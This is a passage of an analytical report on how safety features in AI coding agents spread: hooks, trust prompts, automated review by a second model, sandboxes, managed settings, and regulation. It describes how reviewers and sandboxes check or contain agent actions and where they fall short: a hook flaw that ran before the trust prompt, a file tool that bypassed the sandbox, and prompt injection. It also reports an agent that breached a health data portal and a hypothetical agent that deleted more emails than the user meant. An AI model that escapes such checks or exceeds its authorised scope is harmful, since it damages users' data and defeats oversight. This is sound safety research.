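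Nine of Codex's ten event names match Claude Code's, including the separate Stop events for the main agent and subagents. The tenth, PostCompact, was not in the March copy of Claude Code. Two teams could easily decide independently to let a script run before a tool call, but they would be much less likely to both name an event "UserPromptSubmit" and both give subagents their own Stop event. The court's method in *Altai* would keep these arbitrary details, and they are the strongest evidence of copying between the two products.

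By July, nine of the eleven agents had hooks, all except Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent. In April, wal.sh had already found them in Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Amazon's Kiro as well as Claude Code. Barbaste and colleagues therefore seem to overstate when they write that hooks were still distinctive of Claude Code that month. However, wal.sh listed the ability to block an action only for Claude Code and Kiro. A hook that can't block actions can tidy up code or send a notification, but it can't prevent harm. By July, hooks in Codex and Mistral Vibe could block actions too, and Mistral Vibe's could also rewrite a command before it ran.

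Hooks are easy to build but also easy to get wrong. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports that Claude Code, when starting up, ran hooks from a project's settings file before asking the user whether to trust the folder. An attacker could put a hook in that file. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings. A rival that copies hooks needs to follow the same order.

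Asking users whether they trust a folder is easy to copy, and the convention has spread. Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe and Pi all ignore some of a folder's settings until the user trusts it, and Pi has no other built-in safety gate. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) lists "project trust gates" among Codex's changes in August. Anthropic's changelog mentions project trust on August 4, 2025, but that doesn't establish who had it first.

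### Automated review

Barbaste and colleagues found that automated review spread from Claude Code to Codex between their two editions. Codex's Auto-review is based on a component called Guardian, which checks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. However, the dates suggest that this was not a case of a rival following Anthropic within weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 13 | OpenAI adds Guardian to Codex's public source code |
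| March 24 | Anthropic releases auto mode as a research preview |
| April 23 | OpenAI releases a Codex version with automated review |

*Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the first date. Anthropic released the feature a month before OpenAI did, but OpenAI had written a version eleven days before Anthropic's release. Guardian therefore existed when the April edition came out, so Barbaste and colleagues either missed it or were looking at an older copy.

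OpenAI may still have felt pressure from Anthropic. Navigara's *Charley Cunningham*, a collection of notes that an OpenAI engineer attached to code changes, includes a March 16 note about making Guardian faster on "a very tight timeline". OpenAI might have heard that Anthropic was about to release something similar, or it might have had its own deadline. Unless OpenAI knew of Anthropic's plans, the two companies more likely came up with the idea independently. Both had users who were tired of approving actions, and asking a second model instead is a fairly obvious remedy.

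The two designs also differ. Auto mode reviews shell commands and most other actions with effects outside the project folder. In Codex, the agent works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer sees only requests to go beyond it, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI's account of the feature. OpenAI's version was evidently a substantive safeguard, since in the company's tests the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped what its user wanted.

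A reviewer takes little work to write because it needs only a policy, instructions for a model and some code to enforce the verdict. OpenAI's engineer credited Codex as co-author of the March 16 change, so part of the labor came from the product. Rivals can also start from published work. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation links to the exact policy text, and Anthropic has described its design in detail and lets users print the default rules.

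Running a reviewer adds a continuing cost, because each review is another call to a model. Anthropic's auto mode reduces this cost by reviewing actions in two stages. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work, the fast first stage sent only 8.5% of harmless actions to the slower second stage, which reads almost the same input and can reuse most of the earlier computation. After both stages, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

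OpenAI's sandbox saves money by reducing the number of actions that need review. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without a sandbox, OpenAI might have had to review up to 14 times as many actions, although many of them were probably harmless reads that a simple rule could have allowed. A rival that copies the reviewer without the sandbox will therefore pay more to run it. OpenAI has kept reducing the cost. In September, it stopped Guardian from scoring actions that a person was already approving, according to *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.5 & alpha.6* (Vaughan, 2026).

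A cheap reviewer may also be a worse one. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognizing both danger and what the user wanted. Hermes's optional reviewer is limited to 16 tokens (fragments of text), which is enough to approve, deny or pass the question to the user, but not to reason first. OpenHands avoids the extra model call by having the agent rate the risk of its own actions, though users can add an outside service or fixed rules. Mistral Vibe and OpenCode had no such model-based check in July.

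Hermes's developers credit "Smart Approvals" for their reviewer. That was an early name for Guardian, which OpenAI later released as Auto-review, so they probably worked from OpenAI's early code. Developers may also have borrowed from Anthropic in ways nobody can trace, since they have less reason to acknowledge code that Anthropic never meant to publish than code they can read freely, like Codex's.

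### Operating-system sandboxes

OpenAI had sandboxes six months before Anthropic. NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.39.0*, a copy of OpenAI's release notes from September 2025, lists an update to a section on sandboxing and approvals. Anthropic announced Claude Code's sandbox on October 20. Its explanation cites approval fatigue, which appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, and doesn't mention Codex, so there is no good evidence that OpenAI's example influenced the decision.

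Barbaste and colleagues count the sandbox among the features that take the most work to build, at several thousand lines of code or more. Each operating system needs its own mechanism. Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS, Bubblewrap on Linux, and processes with restricted rights on Windows. It also has to handle exceptions, such as keeping the project's version history read-only inside a folder where the agent may write. Gemini CLI's sandbox took less work because it calls programs that the operating system already provides, whereas OpenAI builds Bubblewrap into Codex. Gemini CLI also removes passwords and access tokens from a command's environment before running it.

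Only Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code had a native sandbox of this kind. OpenHands, Hermes and Mini-SWE-Agent can instead run commands inside a container, a sealed-off environment provided by separate software such as Docker. Supporting containers takes the agent's maker much less work (even Mini-SWE-Agent does it), but the user has to set up the container software. The other five agents (Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw) had no isolation unless the user added it.

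In April, Barbaste and colleagues suspected that larger agents were more likely to have sandboxes, because the two largest agents in the study had the most complete ones. Hermes and OpenCode disproved this. OpenCode has about 578,000 lines of code but no sandbox. Its developers focused on analyzing each command so that permissions could be precise. Hermes's developers worked mainly on scanning files and tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Barbaste and colleagues name five features that spread between the study's two editions, and the sandbox isn't among them.

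For a large company, however, a few thousand lines of code may no longer be much of an obstacle. Codex grew from 621,000 to about 1.12 million lines in three months, so a 5,000-line sandbox would have been about 1% of that growth. Making the sandbox secure and keeping it working on three operating systems is probably harder than writing it. Anthropic learned this with its own products. The established isolation software held up well, and the part that failed was a network filter Anthropic had written itself.

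### The runtime Anthropic gave away

Anthropic published free code with Claude Code's sandbox, in a package called sandbox-runtime. It said one reason was to let outsiders audit the boundary. The package combines Seatbelt and Bubblewrap with a network traffic filter, and includes a command-line tool so developers can use it with agents written in other languages. A rival can therefore connect an existing sandbox instead of building one, but still has to support the users whose work it interrupts.

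Of the tools in the study, only Claude Code and Pi use Anthropic's sandbox package, and Pi uses it only as an optional extension. OpenCode is written in the same programming language as the package but still had no sandbox nine months after Anthropic offered it. Databricks released Omnigent, a program that coordinates other companies' agents, in June 2026 and built its own sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows. wal.sh reports that DeepSeek Harness, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek first published in August, also has its own. Other projects may use Anthropic's package, since these sources cover only a small part of the market.

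Omnigent and DeepSeek Harness both support Windows, where Claude Code's sandbox needs a Linux layer. That might explain why their makers started from scratch. It doesn't explain why OpenCode and Mistral Vibe have no sandbox, since one that worked on two operating systems would still be better than none. Perhaps their users hadn't asked for one, or their developers expected it to break too many ordinary tasks. Either explanation fits the earlier calculation, in which free code didn't help when a safeguard drove away more buyers than it attracted.

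Anthropic's release of its sandbox code was also a smaller change than it might seem, because Codex's sandbox code had already been public for six months. Codex now has a command that runs any program inside its sandbox. Anthropic did, however, package its version for others to reuse.

DeepSeek copied only part of the protection. Its sandbox limits where commands can write files but doesn't control network access, so an agent tricked by an attacker could still send out any secrets it could read. It is stricter than Claude Code's in one respect, since commands won't run if the sandbox can't start. A buyer who saw "sandbox" in both products' feature lists wouldn't know about these differences.

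### Why Pi has no built-in sandbox

Pi's developers left out a sandbox on principle. They argue in their security documentation that a partial one inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". They also say they can't protect users from hostile instructions in the files Pi loads as context. Pi therefore runs its tools with the user's full permissions. Users who want isolation can run all of Pi in a container or install an extension.

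A test by wal.sh gives some support to the worry about partial sandboxes. With Claude Code's sandbox on, a shell command couldn't create a file in the user's home folder, but Claude's file-writing tool created the same file. Though Anthropic documents this limit, a user who has just switched on the sandbox could easily assume it covers both shell commands and the file-writing tool.

Still, this is a better argument for a clear warning than for leaving the sandbox out. A partial sandbox can stop a malicious installation script from reading or sending out a user's keys, if the user configures it to. Most people who install Pi presumably won't build a container around it, so many of them will have no boundary.

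An optional sandbox may attract so little attention that even a careful comparison misses it, and rivals then can't feel much pressure to match it. Until October 2026, the same website said that Claude Code had no operating-system sandbox. Its author had checked the program's help text, which doesn't mention the feature, and corrected the page after a reader pointed to Anthropic's announcement from a year earlier.

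### Did cheap features spread further?

| Feature | Claude Code | Codex | Agents with it in July 2026, out of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning mode | By June 24, 2025 | By July 2026 | At least five |
| Hooks | By July 3, 2025 | By March 27, 2026 | Nine |
| Automated review by a second model | March 24, 2026 | April 23, 2026 | At least three |
| Native sandbox | October 20, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | Three |

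Hooks and planning modes, the features that cost least to build and run, spread furthest. Automated review reached about as many agents in less than four months as native sandboxes did in fifteen, which also fits the idea that a feature's cost slows its spread. But four features are too few to prove this, and hooks had another advantage because customers use them for many things besides safety.

Being easy to copy doesn't guarantee that a feature will spread. Hermes blocks twelve kinds of catastrophic command, such as erasing the whole disk, even when the user has turned off its other checks. Another maker could add a similar list in an afternoon, but Barbaste and colleagues don't describe one in any other agent.

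A safeguard that takes one sentence to add is also easy to remove, because the company loses no investment by deleting it. In April, Mistral Vibe's instructions told the model never to commit, meaning record changes in the project's version history. By July, Mistral had deleted this rule and expected the model to commit under the new instructions. OpenAI dropped a similar rule from the instructions for its newest models and made it a setting. Both companies may have had good reason, since a commit is usually easy to undo and better models need fewer reminders.

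### Safety or compatibility?

Much of the copying had more to do with winning over a rival's users than with protecting them. OpenCode and Copilot CLI read the folder where Claude Code users keep skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. OpenHands accepts Claude Code's plugin format, and DeepSeek Harness can read hook files written for either Claude Code or Codex. This compatibility lets customers try a new product without redoing old work. Codex's hook names fit the same pattern.

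Hermes's reviewer is the best example of copied safety, because users have no old Codex reviewer to bring with them, so its developers gained no compatibility by copying it. Even so, there is no evidence that they added it because they were losing users to a safer product, as a race to the top would require.

Compatibility can still spread protection as a side effect. A company that writes a hook to block dangerous commands in Claude Code may be able to reuse much of it in Codex. Omnigent applies one set of rules to several makers' agents, partly through their hooks, and blocks an action if the check fails. This lets a customer enforce the same limits on every agent it uses, whatever each maker thinks of them. But compatibility can be incomplete. DeepSeek Harness supports only seven of Claude Code's 30 hook events, so a rule attached to any of the others wouldn't run.

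Pi allows a rough comparison of the two motives because its developers had rejected both a sandbox and MCP on principle. They added built-in MCP support on September 29, 2026, but in mid-October, a year after Anthropic published its sandbox code, Pi still had no sandbox of its own.

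## Do enterprises and governments demand the features?

The developers of a free agent such as Pi can leave out a sandbox as long as their users accept the omission. A company that sells agents to banks or hospitals has less freedom, because one customer with thousands of employees can refuse to sign until the company adds a feature. In the test, such customers raise *d*, the share of informed buyers who choose a product based on whether it has a safeguard. Governments can raise *p*, the penalty for lacking one.

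### Settings that employees can't change

Many employers don't want individual employees to decide whether to switch off a safeguard, so agent makers offer managed settings, which an administrator fixes for the whole staff. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, these settings override a developer's own in Claude Code, except in a few cases where a developer's stricter value still applies. An administrator can forbid particular commands and file reads, turn on the sandbox, limit which MCP servers developers connect to, and disable bypass mode.

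The table compares this with four rival products. Its sources are OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls*, Cursor's *Enterprise* and GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*.

| Product | How an administrator blocks bypass mode | Who can enforce this centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A switch in the managed settings | Team and Enterprise plans, or any company that can put a file on its machines |
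| Codex | A list of permitted modes that leaves out Full Access | ChatGPT Business and Enterprise plans, or any company that can put a file on its machines |
| Gemini CLI | No action needed, since staff can't use it unless an administrator allows it | Enterprise customers |
| Cursor | Control over which modes staff can pick | Enterprise plan only |
| GitHub Copilot | A switch in the managed settings | Enterprise accounts |

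Codex administrators can also require Auto-review, which prevents employees from going back to approving requests themselves, and can add their company's rules to the reviewer's policy. The idea has spread beyond these five products. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a similar policy file for the data company's coding agent, with a setting that forces the sandbox on.

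GitHub's version looks copied from Claude Code's, because its engineers are unlikely to have chosen so many of the same names independently. In June 2026, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) introduced a setting called "disableBypassPermissionsMode", which administrators set to "disable". Claude Code's switch has the same name and value, as codenote's *Giving AI Coding CLIs Full Permission to Run Autonomously* shows. That post probably predates OpenAI's April release of automated review for Codex, since it doesn't list the feature. GitHub's product and Claude Code also both read their policy from a file called "managed-settings.json" and call the list of approved plugin sources "strictKnownMarketplaces".

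The motive may again have been compatibility. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* reports a March 2026 survey of 831 software professionals, in which 83% of teams used Copilot, 63% used Claude Code and most used more than one assistant. An administrator who has written a policy for one product can reuse parts of it in the other. But customers were also asking for control. When GitHub gave its Copilot desktop app a separate access policy in July, it said that many customers wanted to manage each Copilot program independently (GitHub, 2026). This is a seller's account, but the feature is minor enough that GitHub had little reason to invent demand for it.

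A company's policy protects it only if the agent loads it. When GitHub (2026) extended managed settings to the desktop app and the Copilot cloud agent, it warned customers that their governance was "only as strong as its least-covered surface". Even then, the switch for bypass mode didn't apply to the cloud agent. If Codex can't download the company's cloud policy and has no valid saved copy, it starts without that policy. Copilot loads its settings from the machine, so they still apply when the network is down. In a Cursor forum thread, *Auto-Run in Sandbox config disappeared in clients*, a customer reported that a centrally controlled sandbox option had disappeared for everyone in the organization, although the audit log showed no changes by an administrator. Saving the settings again fixed the problem.

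Corporate demand also hasn't forced vendors to choose cautious defaults. Google's Gemini CLI blocks bypass mode, extensions and MCP servers for enterprise users until an administrator allows them. But Antigravity, a coding agent Google also sells to companies, by default runs terminal commands without asking and with its sandbox off, according to Google's *Configure AI developer tools settings*. Its defaults do deny the agent access to files outside its working folders and keep the browser and MCP off. On the same page, Google advises administrators to require either human review or the sandbox for commands, so a company that keeps the defaults gets less protection than Google recommends.

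### What three customers wanted

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use Claude Code's automated review. Anthropic published the article in August to promote auto mode as Claude Code's new default, so it chose satisfied customers.

Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, provides the best evidence of demand. Its engineers hated approving prompts, but the company considered bypass mode too dangerous for security and legal reasons. Before Anthropic released auto mode, the Nuro engineer Kai Zhou had started to build a substitute. A hook sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode came out. His work is better evidence than praise because it began before Nuro had a product to endorse. It also shows that a third team,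 besides Anthropic's and OpenAI's, had the idea of automated review by early 2026.

At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, Chad Kunsman wanted the hands-off speed of bypass mode without the risk of a bad prompt or prompt injection getting through. His colleague Martin Emde had seen approval fatigue slow their developers. His team's own analysis found that auto mode had blocked something in roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May. That figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions would have done harm.

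Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees. Its engineering manager Evan Magnussen said that before auto mode, the company managed permissions by curating lists of approved commands by hand. He said the company's confidence came partly from monitoring, and that letting everyone build their own workflows without it would be "very dangerous".

All three companies kept limits of their own. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, and Gusto sends its MCP traffic through a system that inspects it. Magnussen doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Kunsman goes back to checking each action when he works on production systems.

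In these accounts, engineers push for fewer interruptions and the security or legal department rules out bypass mode. Automated review and sandboxes each satisfy both groups. This supports the optimists' view that a large buyer can stop competition from removing every check. The accounts show that the three companies value automated review, but not that it decided a sale. None of them said it had rejected a rival for lacking the feature, or that it would leave Anthropic if the feature disappeared.

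Customers also ask Cursor for opposite things. In *Team Admin specified auto-run whitelist*, an enterprise user wanted administrators to be able to approve some actions in advance, including deleting project files, because waiting for approvals kept stalling the work. In *How do I disable Agents for a Team*, William_MacDonald wanted to turn agents off for his whole team and have a developer check every command before it ran.

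### When isolation shut out the security team

Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so that Claude can't reach the rest of the real one. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, their detection software showed it as a single opaque process, and they asked why they couldn't see inside. Anthropic had to answer that the virtual machine isolating Claude also kept the software out.

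To address this, Anthropic let administrators retrieve event logs afterward, which it admitted isn't the same as live monitoring. It later moved the part of Cowork that plans and makes decisions out of the virtual machine, mainly because the whole product had been unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. Claude now reads and writes files in the user's chosen folders directly on the computer, where detection software can presumably see this activity. Code still runs inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* confirms that, "by design", security tools can't inspect it there.

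Administrators face a similar trade-off. A company can contain Cowork more strongly by requiring it to run entirely inside the virtual machine, but the company then loses some control because the policies it has installed on the employee's computer aren't present there.

In February 2026, the month after Cowork launched, Syracuse University announced that it had disabled the tool for everyone (*Claude Cowork*). Its most critical concern was the lack of central records, since it couldn't see which files Cowork touched or investigate an incident. Its other reasons included data stored only on users' laptops, the risk of prompt injection, and a single switch that turned Cowork on or off for the whole organization.

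Syracuse blocked Cowork but still let people buy access to Claude Code, noting that the university's audit systems covered it. Claude Code was the less contained of the two, because its sandbox is off by default, while Cowork always ran code in a virtual machine. Part of the reason for the decision is that Claude Code is for developers and Cowork was an unfinished product for everybody. Even so, the university put record-keeping first on its list and didn't mention containment as a point in Cowork's favor.

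Anthropic eventually supplied the records, announcing in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* that Enterprise customers could retrieve prompts, responses and tool activity from both products. There is no evidence that Syracuse's complaint caused this, but other buyers had the same complaint. Logs also pass most of the test easily, because a security team can check whether they exist and refuse to buy a product without them, and employees barely notice them. But if buyers mainly demand records, vendors can meet that demand without preventing more harm. Good records do still help a company respond to an accident and set better limits afterward.

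### Surveys point to approval and audit trails

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 38% of companies said they require human approval when an agent exceeds its permitted scope, 24% require a log entry and only 11% block the action automatically. The most common response, human approval, is closer to a permission prompt, which performed badly in Anthropic's own study, than to a sandbox, which blocks actions automatically. But respondents were describing current practice, and many may have had no tool that could block the action.

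Token Security commissioned the survey of 418 IT and security professionals described in The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Other vendors report similar preferences. Okta's *Survey* found that 49% of leaders considered audit trails critical before using agents in production, and Okta sells software that supplies them. Cybersecurity Dive describes a report by the security-testing firm ProjectDiscovery, in which security staff wanted audit trails and limits on access before they adopted AI. All three sponsors profit when companies worry about agents. Syracuse's decision is better evidence because the university sells no security products and gave up a tool some of its staff might have used.

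The surveys also raise doubts about Anthropic's claim that large companies won't let agents into sensitive work without security guarantees. In the survey of 831 software professionals, 97% said they used coding assistants, but only 30% said their use was fully governed. In Salt Security's *AI Coding Assistants and the New Security Challenge* (2026), only 10% of respondents had no security concerns about AI-generated code. Most companies evidently adopt these tools despite their concerns. Anthropic's claim could still hold for the most sensitive work, which these figures don't separate out.

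Managed settings also help only if the company knows which agents its staff use. According to Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue* (2026), another Cloud Security Alliance survey found that just 5% of organizations centralize agent adoption. An employee who installs an unapproved agent or signs in with a personal account may escape the company's policy altogether.

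### What a SOC 2 report covers

Corporate buyers often ask vendors for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls in areas such as security and confidentiality. A Type II report also considers whether the controls worked over a period. Cursor advertises a Type II report, which can reassure customers about, for instance, who at Cursor has access to their data.

In a SOC 2 audit, the auditor applies general criteria to the controls a company describes. A vendor can include its agent's sandbox among those controls, but SOC 2 doesn't require one. It also doesn't limit how often an agent may obey hidden instructions or delete the wrong file. Two vendors can therefore both pass while their agents behave very differently under attack.

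Compliance still affects demand through the customer's own audits. Before Anthropic added session records, Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* advised against using Cowork without extra tools for work that falls under SOC 2 or HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Without those records, a company couldn't show its auditor what Claude had done on a machine. Here too, the demand is for logs. Health data is a partial exception, because Anthropic's sample policy for customers with its HIPAA configuration includes sandboxing, a list of permitted network addresses and protection for credentials. HIPAA has no rules about agents, but it seems to have led Anthropic to recommend safeguards against the harm they can do.

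### What governments required by December 2026

Governments had produced many documents and inquiries by early December 2026, but hardly any required a specific safeguard in an ordinary coding agent.

| Measure | Status | Does it require an agent safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's request for information, and the guidance that followed | Voluntary | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Law, with a disputed start date | Yes, a way for a person to halt the system, but only for high-risk uses |
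| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | No, it lists agent safeguards as options |
| EU product liability directive | Due in national law by December 2026 | No, courts decide whether a product was defective |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No, the December steps concern safety teams and auditors |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Compulsory for the companies questioned | No |
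| Australia's response to the Medicare breach | Planned | None in force |

CAISI's request was at least relevant, because it invited companies to explain how to constrain the environment an agent works in, which is what a sandbox does. The answers imposed no duties, and neither did the October incident guidance or the November draft vocabulary.

In its reply, Anthropic pointed out that NIST's existing guidance covers attackers and people who misuse AI on purpose, but has no category for an agent that works as intended, stays within its permissions and still does harm. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning only that person's recent emails. The agent deletes everything from the last month and everything that person ever sent. NIST's definition of a security incident refers to events "without lawful authority",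 so this arguably wouldn't count as one, because the user had given the agent access to the mailbox. According to Anthropic, a 2024 draft of NIST's guidance on generative AI named misaligned goals as a risk, but the final version dropped the wording. Without a category for such accidents, authorities will find it hard to count them, let alone penalize them.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a safety convention, because it requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied most high-risk duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until December 2027. These duties cover uses such as screening job applicants, but usually not an agent that only edits software. The duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Code of Practice keeps agent safeguards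 optional.

The voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026 now has deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These steps concern how a company organizes its safety work, and a company could meet the December deadline without changing any default in its coding agent. The January standards could become more specific. Karpf's objection to evaluators whose pay depends on the industry also applies to auditors the companies hire themselves.

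The Federal Trade Commission has more power, because companies must answer its subpoenas. CBS News (October 2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (October 2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency was using its existing authority over unfair or deceptive practices. The inquiry doesn't prescribe a safeguard, but it could raise *p* for one kind of failure, because a company may be deceiving its customers if it advertises a protection that doesn't work. That would reward safeguards that work over ones that are merely offered, though companies might also respond by promising less.

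Australia had the most direct reason to act. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in June and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Tighter limits on what the agent could reach might have prevented the breach. A duty to report incidents would have alerted the government sooner, but on its own it would leave the agent's safeguards unchanged.

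### Anthropic's case for "facilitation over prescription"

Anthropic asked the US government to concentrate on measurement, evaluation and information-sharing, and to avoid technical mandates. It argued that no single rule would fit all agents, because a coding agent on a laptop, a browsing agent and a group of agents that delegate work to one another need different controls, and companies are still experimenting with all three. A technical mandate would either fit few products or be too vague to help. Anthropic also warned that strict limits could cause the United States to lose business to less careful competitors.

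Anthropic proposed that NIST collect and share what companies learn from incidents and from users' behavior, as it already does in ordinary cybersecurity. NIST could also describe safe defaults for people who build tools, and how a marketplace should vet those tools. Anthropic cited its experience with CAISI, which had tested several Claude models before release under a voluntary agreement. According to Anthropic, this testing materially improved the models.

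But information changes behavior only if somebody has a reason to act on it. In the market for agent tools, where Anthropic itself sees rewards for speed, a developer can agree with NIST's advice and still ignore it. Google's public advice on Antigravity has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It sensibly recommends reviewing commands or using the sandbox, but the default is still to do neither.

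Managed settings also suggest that a common rule could work for different kinds of agents. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor and Copilot work quite differently, yet each lets some administrators block bypass mode. A government could require that control for every business customer, including those on cheaper plans, without specifying how the agent should review or contain its actions. This modest rule would do nothing for people who work alone, but it would guarantee smaller customers a control that large ones have already obtained.

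Anthropic's position leaves some room for this, since the company suggested that governments could build expectations about measurement into regulation "where appropriate". Its caution is most convincing for safeguards whose value nobody can yet measure, and less so for a control that five competitors have already built, where the remaining question is mostly who gets it.

### Managed accounts and everyone else

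Enterprise demand has mostly produced controls for enterprises. Cursor offers its sandbox on every plan, but only Enterprise customers can enforce it across an organization, control which modes staff use, or get audit logs. When William_MacDonald asked how to make his whole team review commands, a Cursor representative replied that each developer could choose to be asked every time, but that only the Enterprise plan let a company enforce this centrally. The representative still recommended the cheaper plan. William_MacDonald answered that small and medium-sized businesses need these controls too.

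Vendors have a commercial reason to reserve these controls for administrators. If a company will pay more for control over its staff, the vendor earns less by giving that control to everybody. An administrator's switch also doesn't drive away other customers, because individual users never see it. In the test, *d* is high among large buyers and *f* is close to zero for everyone else, so rivals readily copy the switch and leave ordinary users' settings unchanged.

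Claude Code and Codex make these controls more widely available, since any company that manages its own computers can install a policy file. That helps a small firm with a capable IT person. The power to override an employee is no use to a freelancer, who can already change their own settings but would benefit from a better default.

Defaults for individuals have instead followed the vendor's own judgment. Codex's sandbox reached every user because OpenAI turned it on for them, and no evidence suggests that corporate buyers had asked for it. Contrary to what the optimists expect, Anthropic made auto mode, which automates review, the default for Pro, Max and Team users first and let Enterprise customers decide when to opt in. Cowork also starts new tasks with automatic approval on those three plans and manual approval on Enterprise, according to Anthropic's *Cowork for Team and Enterprise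 plans*.

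## Did competition on convenience remove the safeguards?

From February 2025 until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before most risky actions. Anthropic then began using a second model to decide whether to allow them. Pessimists predict changes like this because they expect safeguards that irritate users to disappear once companies compete on convenience. But Anthropic argues that it replaced a weak safeguard with a stronger one. If so, the change removed an annoyance without reducing users' protection.

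### How users escaped the prompt

From October 2025, Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, but only for people who turned it on. Anthropic put the share of prompts that users approved at roughly 93% in spring 2026 and 97% in August.

Refusals had therefore fallen from about 7% to 3%. Users may have grown more careless, but newer models may have made fewer bad requests, or Anthropic may have counted differently the second time. Anthropic's figure for plans is more useful. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were evidently willing to reject some requests, although a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

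Many users avoided permission prompts. By mid-2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. A rule allowing Python is nearly as broad as one allowing every shell command, because a Python program can also delete files or send out data.

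At most 75% of sessions could show the prompt. If dangerous commands were equally common in every session, and users refused 13.6% of them when prompted, as the testers did in Anthropic's study, the prompt stopped roughly 10% of dangerous commands at most. Some people run bypass mode inside throwaway containers, where less can go wrong, so the commands that got through may have done less damage than this estimate suggests. Still, the prompt was already protecting few people long before Anthropic replaced it.

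In an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*) also found that 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

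Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users might hear of more incidents and also approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents weren't a random sample and described their own behavior, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general. But the survey gives little reason to think that warnings alone would have kept the approval prompt effective.

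Part of the problem is that the prompt can show users too little to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026; "YOLO" is a common nickname for bypass mode) traces 105 of the 290 problem reports it studied partly to the user's review. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave them too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains, so even a user who reads the request carefully may approve something harmful.

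In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people tested a system that lets users set the scope of a permission. Before the test, 13 of them said they used "always allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. They granted limited permissions 46.3% of the time with the new system, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary design, and the new system could reuse their earlier answers for 41.9% of the agent's actions. The study is tiny, but it suggests that makers could still have improved permission prompts when they began to drop them.

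### How auto mode decides

Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a project's version history. Claude lists the branches on the company's server and prepares to delete those that match a pattern. This happened inside Anthropic. In auto mode, the action now goes through the following steps, which Anthropic's *permission modes* sets out in more detail:

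1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can forbid a command, always ask about it or always allow it. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that would let the agent run any code, such as a rule for all Python commands.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder. The first time the agent wants to read a file outside that folder, the user gets a question.
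3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewing model. It compares the action with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with what the user authorized.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer way. Repeated blocks bring back the permission prompts.

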